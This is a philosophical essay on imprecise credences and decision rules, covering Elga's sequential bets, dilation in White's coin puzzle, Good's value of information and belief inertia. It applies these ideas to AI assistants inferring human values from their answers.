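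Γ-maximin avoids the trap because it gives each row of the table a single number. An agent that keeps one fixed ranking of the rows, learns nothing between the offers and correctly predicts its own choices will end up with the top-ranked row. Signing neither is never the top-ranked row, because signing both is 5 points better under each hypothesis. This holds wherever the zeros of the two scales lie, although moving a zero can change which of the other three rows ranks highest. Elga also notes a separate drawback of the rule, which is that it can make an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

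In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves the result for Γ-maximin with any range of credences, assuming that the agent knows its own beliefs, remembers its first choice and expects to choose rationally the second time. He also shows that, under the same assumptions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit refusing both bets.

Chandler's proof for E-admissibility fills a gap in Elga's reasoning. What A is worth depends partly on what the agent expects to do about B, and Elga had left this out. Take a set with two members, one certain that the claim is true and one certain that it is false, and suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to take or refuse B whatever it does about A. For the member certain that the claim is true, taking A is worth the average of 5 and −10, which is −2.5, and refusing A is worth the average of 15 and 0, which is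 7.5. Refusing A is therefore admissible. Refusing B afterwards is admissible too, because the other member favours it. (Chandler's own calculation uses the member certain that the claim is false, which actually favours taking A, but his conclusion is correct.)

Chandler also doubts that refusing both bets is obviously irrational. Everyone agrees that an agent should not pick an option when another on offer is better whatever happens, but the mayor never chooses between both reforms and neither. On Tuesday she signs or rejects one reform, and once she rejects it, she can no longer sign both. Elga's premise therefore needs other support, but he concedes that he has no further argument for it and can only ask readers to imagine the agent vividly.

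Several defenders of credal sets accept the double refusal. Levi, whom Elga quotes, thought that an agent need not use the same distribution in two different decisions, and that a rule requiring this would make judgments of probability too rigid over time. Seidenfeld passed on a remark attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who would bet neither for nor against a claim at odds of 1 to 2, and commented that cowards may be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that without them an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

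Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* compares such an agent to a person in a moral dilemma. Someone torn between two duties may act on one, change her mind without learning anything new, and then act on the other. We don't usually call her irrational, even if she ends up serving both badly. Similarly, an agent with a credal set may act on one member and later on another. The comparison fits the mayor if she sides with green space on Tuesday and, after a bad night, with housing on Wednesday. It is a weaker defence if she already expects on Tuesday to change her mind, because she can then foresee rejecting both reforms when signing both would be worth 5 on either hypothesis.

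*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) offers a way to accept Elga's premise and keep the set, by treating disagreement among its members as philosophers often treat vague words. A man of middling height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, because he counts as tall on some reasonable cutoffs and not on others. Likewise, neither of the mayor's refusals is clearly permissible or clearly impermissible, because each is permissible according to some members of her set and impermissible according to others. But at least one of the two is impermissible according to every member, so she has clearly made a mistake, though neither day is clearly the one on which she made it.

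So Elga's argument counts against E-admissibility and maximality as complete instructions for action. An agent that applies either rule to each act separately, without a plan or a record of its earlier choices, can end up with less than it could have had under every hypothesis it takes seriously, which cannot happen to an agent with a sharp credence. But this does not show that a rational agent's credences must be sharp, because Γ-maximin and Caprice both avoid the loss without reducing the set to a single distribution.

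### A dollar in one of two boxes

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a puzzle about sets of values that arises with a single decision. It concerns preferences that are insensitive to mild sweetening, meaning that a person who has no preference between two options still has none after a small improvement to either, as with the resurfaced mountain road.

*Hard Choices Made Harder* presents the puzzle with two opaque boxes, a coin toss and a voucher for a ski holiday. Suppose the other prize is a week by the sea, and the larger box contains an extra dollar.

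| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski holiday and $1 | Week by the sea and $1 |
| Regular box | Week by the sea | Ski holiday |

A set of reward functions can represent the person's values, with some functions ranking the ski holiday first and others the sea holiday. If one function assigns 10 to the ski holiday and 4 to the sea holiday, and another reverses those numbers, both give the regular box an expected value of 7. Both give the larger box 7 plus whatever value they assign to a dollar. The two boxes have the same chance of each holiday, so only the dollar affects the comparison. Every function in the set therefore ranks the larger box higher, and under any rule that follows the functions when they are unanimous, the person should take it.

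Yet once the boxes are open, she will not prefer the contents of the larger one. If the coin landed heads, she will have no preference between a ski holiday plus a dollar and a week by the sea. If it landed tails, she will have no preference either.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, concludes that the chooser may take either box. In her example, a donor has money for either a free meal programme or a school arts programme, neither of which is better. One office lies to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and every one of the donor's value functions gives driving east and offering him a lift the higher expected value. Schoenfield thinks that driving west is also permissible. She argues that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, and the donor is certain that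 the eastern trip will not turn out better than the western one. On her view, a theory that still requires the donor to go east treats expected value as if it mattered for its own sake.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the opposite answer in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They consider two gambles, each giving an equal chance of a career as a lawyer, who earns more, or as a poet, who finds more fulfilment. One gamble adds a dollar of salary whichever career results. The gambles are therefore equal in fulfilment, but that one is slightly better in pay. Someone who cares only about pay and fulfilment has a reason to prefer it and no reason to prefer the other. The advantage disappears only if she ignores the reasons behind her preferences and looks just at whether she prefers one final outcome to another.

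They also answer the argument that the person may defer to her better-informed self, who will have no preference between the contents of the boxes. Suppose one gamble pays a little extra on heads and another pays the same extra on tails. She knows her informed self will prefer one to the other, but she should be indifferent now. So an attitude she is certain to have after the toss need not be the right one to have before it.

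I think the case for taking the dollar is better, and it is beyond dispute when the set represents ignorance of a fact about which holiday is better. In that case the person cannot be certain that neither box is better, as Schoenfield's argument requires, so the argument applies only when the values themselves are incomparable. It doesn't help the mayor either, since signing both reforms is better than signing neither on each hypothesis, and Schoenfield's principle would require her to choose signing both if she were offered the two plans together.

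### Trading down

Some economists treat incomparability and indifference as the same thing, because an agent must eventually choose and its choice shows what it prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two lead to different behaviour. A small improvement to one option settles the choice for an indifferent agent, but may not for an agent that finds the options incomparable. A trader can exploit this difference.

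The trader uses a money pump, a series of swaps that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. Suppose the agent has a ski holiday with $100 of spending money and cannot rank a ski holiday against a week by the sea, even when one comes with $100 more than the other. The trader makes four offers.

| Offer | Agent that ignores its past choices | Agent that remembers them |
|---|---|---|
| Sea and $50, for ski and $100 | Accepts | Accepts |
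| Ski and $50 | Accepts | Refuses, having given up ski and $100 |
| Sea with no money | Accepts | Refuses, since it holds sea and $50 |
| Ski with no money | Accepts | Refuses, having given up ski and $100 |
| Final holding | Ski with no money | Sea and $50 |

The forgetful agent only swaps between things it cannot rank, so no swap goes against its preferences, but it ends with the holiday it started with and $100 less. The other agent also never accepts anything worse than something it has already given up. It ends with a holding it cannot rank against its first one, so it has not lost by its own standards.

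Francis and Gustafsson note that money pumps against incomplete preferences, which Gustafsson set out in 2022, need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it wants each swap and will even pay for it. An agent with incomplete preferences may make each swap or decline it. To conclude that this agent is irrational because it may lose money, one has to assume that its earlier choices have no bearing on what it may do now. Elga relied on the same assumption about Sally, and the same reply is available here. The agent has no preference between the sea holiday with $50 and the ski holiday with $50, so letting its memory of earlier choices decide never makes it act against its preferences.

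Caprice also stops the pump, because no single member of the set permits both trades. Accepting the first offer requires a member that values the week by the sea at least $50 above the ski holiday, and accepting the second requires one that values it no more than the ski holiday. But Caprice is stricter than the memory rule. Suppose the council from the earlier example holds permission for the flats, swaps it for the small houses of plan C, and then turns down the park. The memory rule allows this because plan C is not worse than either of the plans the council gave up. Caprice forbids it because the swap requires a weight on housing of at most 0.4 and the refusal requires one of at least 0.6. The memory rule amounts to maximality applied across time, and Caprice to E-admissibility applied across time, so the disagreement over plan C returns whenever an agent meets its options one by one.

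The memory rule also needs a broad definition of what an agent has given up. The mayor who rejected the building reform never held both reforms, so a record of past holdings would not stop her from rejecting the tree reform as well. The record has to include every combination she could have reached, and that list can double with each new offer. An agent with one sharp weighting does not need this record.

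## A fair coin tied to an unsettled moral claim

The mayor learned nothing between Tuesday and Wednesday, but learning can also cause trouble for an agent with a credal set. Learning something true can turn an exact credence into a wide range, and the agent can know beforehand that this will happen whatever it learns. The philosopher Roger White drew attention to this problem in 2010 with a puzzle about a painted coin.

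Let X be the claim that a promise still binds after the person who received it has died, and suppose an agent's credal set contains every credence in X from 0.2 to 0.8. (White used a claim the agent knows nothing about, with a range from 0 to 1.) Jack knows whether X is true. He paints over a fair coin so that nobody else can tell heads from tails, then writes "X" on one side and "not-X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "X" facing up. How confident should the agent now be that it landed heads?

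Before the toss, every member gives heads 0.5, because the coin is fair whatever Jack wrote on it. Take a member whose credence in X is x. "X" can come up in two ways: the coin lands heads and X is true, which has probability x/2, or it lands tails and X is false, which has probability (1 − x)/2. Together these make 1/2, so conditionalising gives

P(heads | "X" uppermost) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

If "not-X" comes up, the same calculation gives 1 − x.

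| Member's credence in X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, after "X" | Heads, after "not-X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The agent's credence in heads therefore goes from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.8 whether "X" or "not-X" comes up. This is an example of dilation, where the interval for a claim widens whichever result of an observation the agent learns. The agent's credence in X doesn't change, because each member of the set assigns probability 0.5 to "X" coming up whether or not X is true.

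Topey explains in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that an agent that sees "X" facing up knows that X is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so it can no longer hold different credences in the two. It must either widen its credence in heads or narrow its credence in X to 0.5. If it narrows its credence in X, it would have to do the same after seeing "not-X". Since the toss is no evidence about X either way, this implies that its credence in X should have been 0.5 from the start. White accepted this conclusion and thought the mistake was having a range for X.

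The only sharp credence in X that makes the puzzle disappear is 0.5. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in X moves to 0.6 in heads after "X" and to 0.4 after "not-X".

### When an answer contains a moral word

An assistant that learns from its user can face the same problem. Suppose a grandfather tosses a fair coin each Christmas to decide whether to give his grandchildren equal shares or give more to the poorest. The assistant that keeps the family accounts needs to record which he did. Its user, who was there, says only that the grandfather was fair this year, and its designers have told it to treat her judgments of fairness as correct. Let X now be the claim that equal shares are fairer than giving more to the poorest, again with credences from 0.2 to 0.8.

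"Fair" indicates equal shares if X is true and shares by need if X is false. The assistant's credence in equal shares therefore widens from 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.8, and it would have done the same if the user had called him unfair. The assistant could have avoided this by asking whether every child got the same amount, but an assistant that receives only ratings of good and bad can't ask that.

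This result depends heavily on the designers' instruction. If they assume instead that the user judges fairness correctly with probability r, the credence in equal shares after "fair" is rx + (1 − r)(1 − x). With r at 0.75, that credence ranges only from 0.35 to 0.65, and with r at 0.5 it stays at 0.5.

If the bank statements turn up and show equal shares, the assistant would also, oddly, have to conclude from the instruction that equal shares are fairer. In the same way, anyone who saw "X" uppermost and then learned that the coin had landed heads would know that X is true. So if no obtainable evidence can settle X, nobody can ever find out how the coin landed. If nobody has special insight into fairness, the user's answer reveals only what she thinks is fair, and the assistant can ask her about that. White's puzzle is therefore less of a problem for irreducible value uncertainty than for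 ignorance of a fact that somebody knows. It still matters when the moral question and the related fact both stay hidden and the agent must act anyway.

### The reflection objection

White's most formal argument uses the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. The principle says that, supposing your credence in a claim will be r tomorrow, your credence in it today should be r. It has exceptions, such as when you expect to forget something or to be drunk, but the agent watching Jack expects only to learn something and to respond rationally. The agent knows that its credence in heads will run from 0.2 to 0.8 however the coin lands. By reflection, its credence should already have that range, which is absurd for a coin that it knows to be fair.

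Each member taken alone satisfies the principle, and only the range as a whole seems to violate it. For the member at 0.8, the updated probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, which averages to 0.5. The same holds for a member at any x, since the average of x and 1 − x is always 0.5.

The philosopher James Joyce replied that the agent's two possible states of belief differ, although they give the same range for heads. He called them "complementary". After "X", every member has the same credence in heads as in X. After "not-X", each member's credences in heads and in X add up to 1. Bradley and Steele, among others, draw the same lesson, that a credal set contains more information than the intervals derived from it, as with Wheeler's soup can. The difference can also affect action. For example, a ticket might pay 1 if X is true and cost 1 if the coin landed heads. After "X"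 it is worth exactly 0, and after "not-X" it is worth anything from −0.6 to 0.6, depending on the member.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, before the toss, the agent's credence in the coin landing heads with "X" uppermost was already imprecise. In this example it was x/2, so it ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.

Topey finds Joyce's reply inadequate because sharp credences can also differ in this way, and nobody thinks that makes reflection inapplicable. In his example, Mark disgraced himself at his birthday party and can't remember who was there. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there, and 0.7 each for Becky and Carl. Tomorrow Jill will tell him either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that the same is true of Amanda and Carl. By Topey's figures, Mark's credence that Amanda was there will be 0.5 after either report, so he should clearly move to 0.5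 now, even though the two reports would leave him with different beliefs about how Amanda's attendance is connected with the others'. (If the three guests' attendance was independent and Jill picks at random when both reports are true, the right figure is about 0.43, but the argument only needs it to be the same after either report.) Topey concludes that a difference in how heads is linked to X is not a difference in the agent's credence in heads.

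He is right that pointing to a difference between the two states isn't enough. But the birthday case differs from the coin in a more important way, because Mark knows what his credence about Amanda will be. In the coin case, the credence in heads of every member of the credal set except the one at 0.5 may become either x or 1 − x, and the agent can foresee only the spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a group of people with sharp but different opinions about X. Everyone in the group can predict that they will disagree about heads after the toss, but none of them has any reason to change their mind beforehand. A version of reflection that applies to whole ranges would require the group to disagree about a fair coin before the toss, and it's hard to see what would justify that.

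Dilation shows that a wider interval in a credal set doesn't necessarily mean less evidence. After the toss, the agent has more evidence than before, yet its interval for heads is wider. Its earlier credence of 0.5 was precise because the set-up was symmetric.

### Does the toss have anything to do with heads?

Much of the resistance to dilation comes from a feeling that the visible side of the coin is irrelevant to whether it landed heads. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler attribute this feeling to a confusion between kinds of independence. Two events are stochastically independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Under a single distribution, this is equivalent to each event being uninformative about the other, but under a credal set it isn't. Complete stochastic independence requires the product rule to hold for every member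 of the set, whereas epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning about one event leaves the lower and upper probabilities of the other unchanged.

Their example of the difference is a fat coin that lands black side up with probability 0.3, white side up with probability 0.3, and on its edge otherwise. An announcer reports the colour of each toss but, when the coin lands on its edge, says "black" or "white" for reasons nobody else knows. On each of two tosses, the probability of hearing "black" lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Hearing one announcement doesn't change that range for the other, so each is irrelevant to the other. Yet when the second toss lands on its edge, the announcer may be matching its colour to the first, so the two announcements are correlated under some distributions in the set.

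Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation cannot happen if the two events are independent under every member of the set. Some members must treat them as positively correlated and others as negatively correlated. White's coin fits this pattern. If "X" uppermost and heads were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25, but the member at 0.8 makes it 0.4 and the member at 0.2 makes it 0.1. Only the member at 0.5 treats the visible side as irrelevant, so anyone who insists that it is irrelevant has already assumed White's answer.

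Pedersen and Wheeler nevertheless distinguish proper from improper dilation. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. When an agent sees the second toss land heads, their credence that the first did too goes from 0.5 to the range from 0 to 1. Pedersen and Wheeler consider this dilation proper because the set correctly records that the tosses may be connected, and the wider range is a warning of that. Dilation is improper when the set leaves out something the agent knows about how the events are related.

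They think White's puzzle may be of the improper kind. Their version replaces X with a coin of unknown bias, and an announcer says whether it matched a fair coin. In their view, White was wrong to infer that the announcement and the fair coin must be independent, and Joyce was wrong to think that dilation was unavoidable. They construct a model in which the announcement leaves the credence in heads at 0.5, although the result of the fair coin still dilates the credence that the coins match. They offer the model more to show that credal sets are flexible enough to accommodate both intuitions than as the correct account. The model uses one set of distributions to answer the question about heads and another to answer the question about matching, so it gives up the simple picture of one committee whose members each conditionalise.

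Their practical defence of staying at 0.5 is a game in which a guesser bets on how the fair coin landed whenever the announcer says that the coins match. A correct guess wins a euro and a wrong guess loses one. If the guesser chooses heads or tails by tossing another fair coin, the expected gain is zero whatever the bias of the unknown coin. As they acknowledge, if the guesser uses any other strategy, an opponent who knows it can pick a bias that bankrupts the guesser. This weakens the argument, because someone whose credence in heads really is 0.5 has no reason to prefer a random guess to always saying heads, while the guesser here needs the random guess for protection. The game seems to show how to act safely with a dilated credence, rather than that the credence did not dilate.

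According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hart and Titelbaum (2015) argue that dilation seems strange because people have poor intuitions about learning that one claim is true if and only if another is, even with sharp credences. Their explanation is plausible for White's coin, since a person who is 90% sure of X ought to become 90% sure of heads on seeing "X", which also feels wrong. It can't explain every case, because the person who sees the second of two tosses learns a plain fact. Gong and Meng (2017) treat dilation as a sign of a badly specified statistical inference, not a defect of imprecise probabilities. The case of the grandfather's assistant fits their diagnosis fairly well, since a more realistic assumption about the user shrinks the effect.

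### Paying not to look

Disagreement about heads becomes a problem when a single agent has to act. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on Jack's coin that pays 1.1 on heads and loses 0.9 on tails. If the agent bets without looking at the coin, every member values the bet at 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. After "X" comes up, a member values it at 1.1x − 0.9(1 − x) = 2x − 0.9, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.7. The range is the same after "not-X".

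After either result, a Γ-maximin agent judges the bet by its lower expectation of −0.5 and refuses it. Looking at the coin therefore leaves the agent with 0, while betting without looking is worth 0.1. If the agent can foresee its refusal, it will give up any amount below 0.1 to avoid seeing the coin, even though the information is free and true.

No agent with a sharp credence would do this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that will update by conditionalisation and then maximise expected value, provided that looking doesn't change the options or their payoffs. Let p(e) be the probability of a result e, and V(a, e) the expected value of an act a after that result. An agent that chooses blind gets the largest value of Σ p(e)V(a, e) that any single act a can achieve. An agent that looks first can choose the best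 act for each e. It could always choose the act it would have taken blind, so it does at least as well in every term of the sum. For example, an agent with a sharp credence of 0.8 in X would take Jack's bet after "X", where it is worth 0.7, and refuse it after "not-X", where it is worth −0.5, so looking raises its expected value from 0.1 to 0.35. With a credence of 0.5 it would take the bet either way, and looking would not change its expected value.

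After Good's proof appeared, Levi and Seidenfeld sent him an example of dilation, which he mentioned in a 1974 paper. His theorem holds for each member of the set but fails for the Γ-maximin agent, because different members cause the refusal after different results. The member at 0.2 causes it after "X", and the member at 0.8 causes it after "not-X". The four possible plans for an agent that looks show this.

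| Plan after looking | Value to a member with credence x in X | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whichever side comes up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bet only if "X" comes up | x − 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Bet only if "not-X" comes up | 0.55 − x | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every member of the set prefers always betting to never betting. If the Γ-maximin agent could bind itself to a plan, it would choose to bet whichever side came up, and looking at the coin would not make it worse off. Γ-maximin did well on the mayor's two reforms only because she learned nothing between them. Once the agent learns something, the rule can rank the acts differently from how it ranked the plans.

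E-admissibility is more permissive. After "X", taking the bet is best for members with x of at least 0.45 and refusing is best for those with x of at most 0.45, so the agent may do either. It may also do either after "not-X". The agent may therefore refuse after both results. This is like the mayor's double refusal, except that only one of the refusals takes place here.

Whether such an agent should look at the coin depends on what it expects to do afterwards. Suppose it expects to take the bet with probability q whichever side comes up. Under every member of the set, looking is then worth 0.1q and betting blind is worth 0.1. If q is one half, every member ranks paying less than 0.05 to bet blind above looking. If those are the only two options, E-admissibility requires the agent to pay. So replacing Γ-maximin with E-admissibility isn't enough by itself to restore Good's result.

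According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele argued in 2016 that part of Good's result can be saved for credal sets. One way to do this, which works for any free information, is for the agent to pick a member of its set before looking and resolve to do, after each result, whatever that member then ranks highest. Each of those acts will be E-admissible, because the updated member is in the updated set. By Good's proof, looking and then following that member has at least as much expected value under that member as any act chosen without looking. An E-admissible agent can therefore always find a permissible plan that includes looking.

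This solves the problem only if the agent stays with one member from the moment it decides to look until it acts, a requirement much like Caprice's. An agent that doesn't trust itself to do that may still have to give something up to avoid looking. A Γ-maximin agent can't use this solution without a way to bind itself, because under its rule it will refuse once it has looked. The agent also has to pick the member without any evidence favouring it.

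But the sharp agent made that same arbitrary choice at the outset, and Good's theorem doesn't protect it from the consequences. Looking is worth an extra 0.25 to the agent that gives X a credence of 0.8, because it plans to bet only after "X". Under a credence of 0.2, that plan is worth −0.25, which is 0.35 less than betting without looking. If nothing supports 0.8 over 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will expect to benefit from looking, and both the size and the sign of the benefit depend on a credence it had no reason to choose.

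## Two value hypotheses that predict the same human answers

Two hypotheses about what a person values may give the same probability to every answer she could ever give. Her answers then can't help a learner choose between them, so its initial credences will always determine which one it favors. This is worse than the case of Jack's coin, where Jack might eventually say whether X was true.

### Ten answers

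Suppose an assistant runs a woman's television in the evening and asks after each episode whether to play another. It considers three reward functions. Under R1, the episodes are worth more to her than the sleep she loses. Under R2, the sleep is worth more, but late in the evening she finds it hard to say no. Under R3, she would rather be reading. The assistant expects a "yes" with probability 0.9 if R1 or R2 is right, and with probability 0.3 if R3 is right.

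The learner's credence in R3 is 0.4. A sharp learner splits the other 0.6 equally between R1 and R2. A learner with a credal set lets R1's share of that 0.6 be anything from 20% to 80%, so its credences in R1 range from 0.12 to 0.48.

| What she has answered | Credence in R3 | R1, sharp learner | R1, credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| One "yes" | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 |
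| Ten "yes" | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| One "no" instead | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

Each "yes" divides the odds on R3 by three, so ten of them divide the odds by 59,049. The odds between R1 and R2 never change, because both hypotheses give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. The sharp learner therefore ends at 0.5 and the set ends at 0.2 to 0.8, and neither will move however many more episodes she watches.

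The width of the interval for R1 has grown from 0.36 to 0.6 because R1 and R2 gained the credence that R3 lost, while R1's share of their joint credence still ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. This isn't dilation, because a "no" would have narrowed the interval.

Now she asks the assistant to stop bothering her with questions and do whatever is best for her. It has three options.

| Option | Worth under R1 | Worth under R2 | Value at 0.5 | Range over the set |
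|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep playing | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 to 8 |
| Switch off at eleven | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 to 6.4 |
| One more episode, then off | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 to 4.8 |

The sharp learner keeps playing. Had its designers put R1's share at 0.44 it would have played one more episode, and at 0.4 it would have switched off at eleven. With the credal set, E-admissibility and maximality permit all three options, while Γ-maximin and minimax regret choose one more episode. (For plans of many steps the same rules apply, but the computation is much harder.)

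### Where such pairs come from

R1 and R2 each combine a claim about what she wants with a claim about how her wants turn into answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The paper proves that for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour, because a planner may ignore the reward function and output that behaviour regardless. This holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer would teach it nothing.

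A preference for simple explanations does not rule such planners out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and its reward function together. Among the simplest explanations they found three absurd ones, in which the woman wants exactly whatever she does, wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or always does the opposite of what she wants. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the reward function and the planner.

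If a simplicity prior gave a reward function and its negative equal credence, their average would be zero for every act, and a sharp learner would be indifferent between helping her and harming her. A credal set does no better, because any act that beats another under a reward function loses to it under the negative, so maximality rules nothing out. Both representations still need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that nobody can deduce from behaviour. A designer might assume that regret the next morning reveals a mistake the night before. Without that assumption, her regret is just more behaviour, and a supporter of R1 can attribute it to a bad mood in the morning.

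*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two authors, explains why this matters more for values than for physics. Suppose a theory says that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but nobody needs to care, since both give the right predictions. Data can't separate two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour either, but a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

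Their theorem allows any planner, but data can settle more under narrower assumptions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the data determine how a person's reward function ranks every policy if the learner's model of behaviour is correct and is one of two common models in which people choose noisily but sensibly. It also shows that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that fit behaviour in one environment equally well but can predict different behaviour in a new one. It also reports a 2021 proof that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward function up to a constant.

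### Watching and intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem like the learner's. An observer sees a user choose repeatedly among options that succeed or fail, but sees neither the outcomes nor how the user perceives them. Suppose one cook's new dishes succeed 40% of the time and she mistakes a quarter of the failures for successes, so she perceives success 55% of the time. Another cook's new dishes succeed 55% of the time, and she perceives every outcome accurately. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, their choices have the same probability distribution over any number of rounds. An observer who starts with a credence of 0.3 that the cook is the biased one will therefore still have that credence after any number of meals.

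Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer who can intervene sometimes does better. A user with confirmation bias is more likely to overlook a failure the more she expects success. If the observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, but a biased user who began confident enough will probably carry on. With enough forced failures, the observer can make the chance of misidentifying the user as small as it likes. The test can't detect a bias that makes a user sometimes miss successes but never failures, because biased and unbiased users then both perceive the forced failures correctly.

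So whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the learner may do as well as on what it may see. An assistant could spoil a woman's dinners to find out how she thinks, but many people would forbid this, and an assistant under such a ban would remain uncertain.

People's comparisons of two answers from a language model have a similar gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention. Suppose people choose one answer over another 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1. With no default tendency, the reward difference may be 1 with full attention, or 10 with a tenth of the attention because the flaw in the worse answer is hard to spot. With full attention and a default tendency of 2 towards the answer people usually choose, the difference may even be −1,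 which makes that answer the worse one. More comparisons only measure the 73% more exactly, and Xing points out that a prior over rewards can't recover the truth by itself either.

A different kind of measurement can help separate value hypotheses that predict the same answers. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars lay closer to a target angle, Xing finds that a choice carried about 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits. That is still a small amount, but anyone who treats two value hypotheses as inseparable should first ask what else they could record.

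### Sets that cannot learn

A credal set can also show belief inertia, failing to narrow even when the evidence is informative. Suppose the television assistant starts with every credence in R3 strictly between 0 and 1. After ten "yes" answers, the member that started at 0.99998 has dropped to 0.5, and members that started even closer to 1 are at 0.9 or 0.99. Every member has updated on the same answers, but because some started arbitrarily close to 1, the set still contains every credence between 0 and 1. If the set had run from 0.1 to 0.9, its highest credence in R3 would now be 0.00015.

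R1's range stays fixed at 0.2 to 0.8 for a different reason. R1 and R2 predict the same human answers, so no member of the set shifts credence between them, and a sharp prior wouldn't either. Belief inertia is a real drawback of using sets, since any sharp prior for R3 strictly between 0 and 1 would eventually have led to rejecting R3.

Philosophers usually discuss inertia using a coin of unknown bias. Joyce holds that credences should be no more precise than the evidence warrants, and he accepts that an agent who starts with the widest possible set of credences will learn nothing from a thousand tosses. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how tosses should change their opinion. In his words, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." He also sketches how people less strict than himself could avoid this inertia, by excluding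 members of the set that start with an extreme credence in heads or rule out some range of biases.

Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, proves that this way out fails. Consider a member of the set whose opinion about the coin is as firm as if it had already seen 85,000 heads and 15,000 tails. Its initial credence in heads is 0.85, which isn't extreme, and it rules nothing out. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its credence is still 0.847. Vallinder shows that for any credence inside the starting interval and any sequence of tosses, some permitted member has that credence after the tosses.

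The solution is to limit how stubborn the members of the set can be. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails, but that appears to be a slip, since it only limits the starting credence, which his own theorem shows is insufficient. Limiting the total number of imagined tosses does work. Suppose every member starts as if it had seen exactly two tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. The credence in heads then starts anywhere between 0 and 1, and after the 1,000 tosses it lies between 0.499 and 0.501. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book discussed the trouble some imprecise models have with learning, built his own models of near-ignorance this way. An agent can thus start with no opinion about the next toss and still learn quickly, as long as all the members learn at the same rate. But no evidence settles what that rate should be, so Joyce can't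 accept this solution without giving up his reason for using sets.

The philosopher Susanna Rinard (2013) rejected credences as wide as 0 to 1 because they have odd effects on comparisons. For example, if its credence in R3 takes every value between 0 and 1, the assistant can't judge R3 more likely than a one-in-a-million lottery win.

Vallinder argues that the problem extends well beyond coins. If a credal set must contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, as Joyce's reasoning requires, then it contains almost every distribution before any evidence arrives. The credence in any claim that could be true or false therefore runs from 0 to 1. That range doesn't change unless the evidence logically entails the claim or its negation, which evidence almost never does. Vallinder tentatively suggests either admitting that the choice of a starting set is partly subjective or giving the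 distributions in the set weights that change with the evidence.

The most direct repair is to drop members that predicted badly, but the result can depend on the order of the answers and on whether they are batched. Suppose the assistant discards every member that gave an answer a probability of 0.35 or less, and the woman says "yes" once and "no" once. If the "yes" comes first, the surviving members finish with credences in R3 between 0.83 and 0.96. If the "no" comes first, they finish between 0.63 and 0.79, and no original member survives both orders. If ten "yes" answers arrive as a single batch, the assistant discards every member, because none gave the batch a probability above 0.349. Vallinder notes both faults and adds that any threshold goes beyond the evidence.

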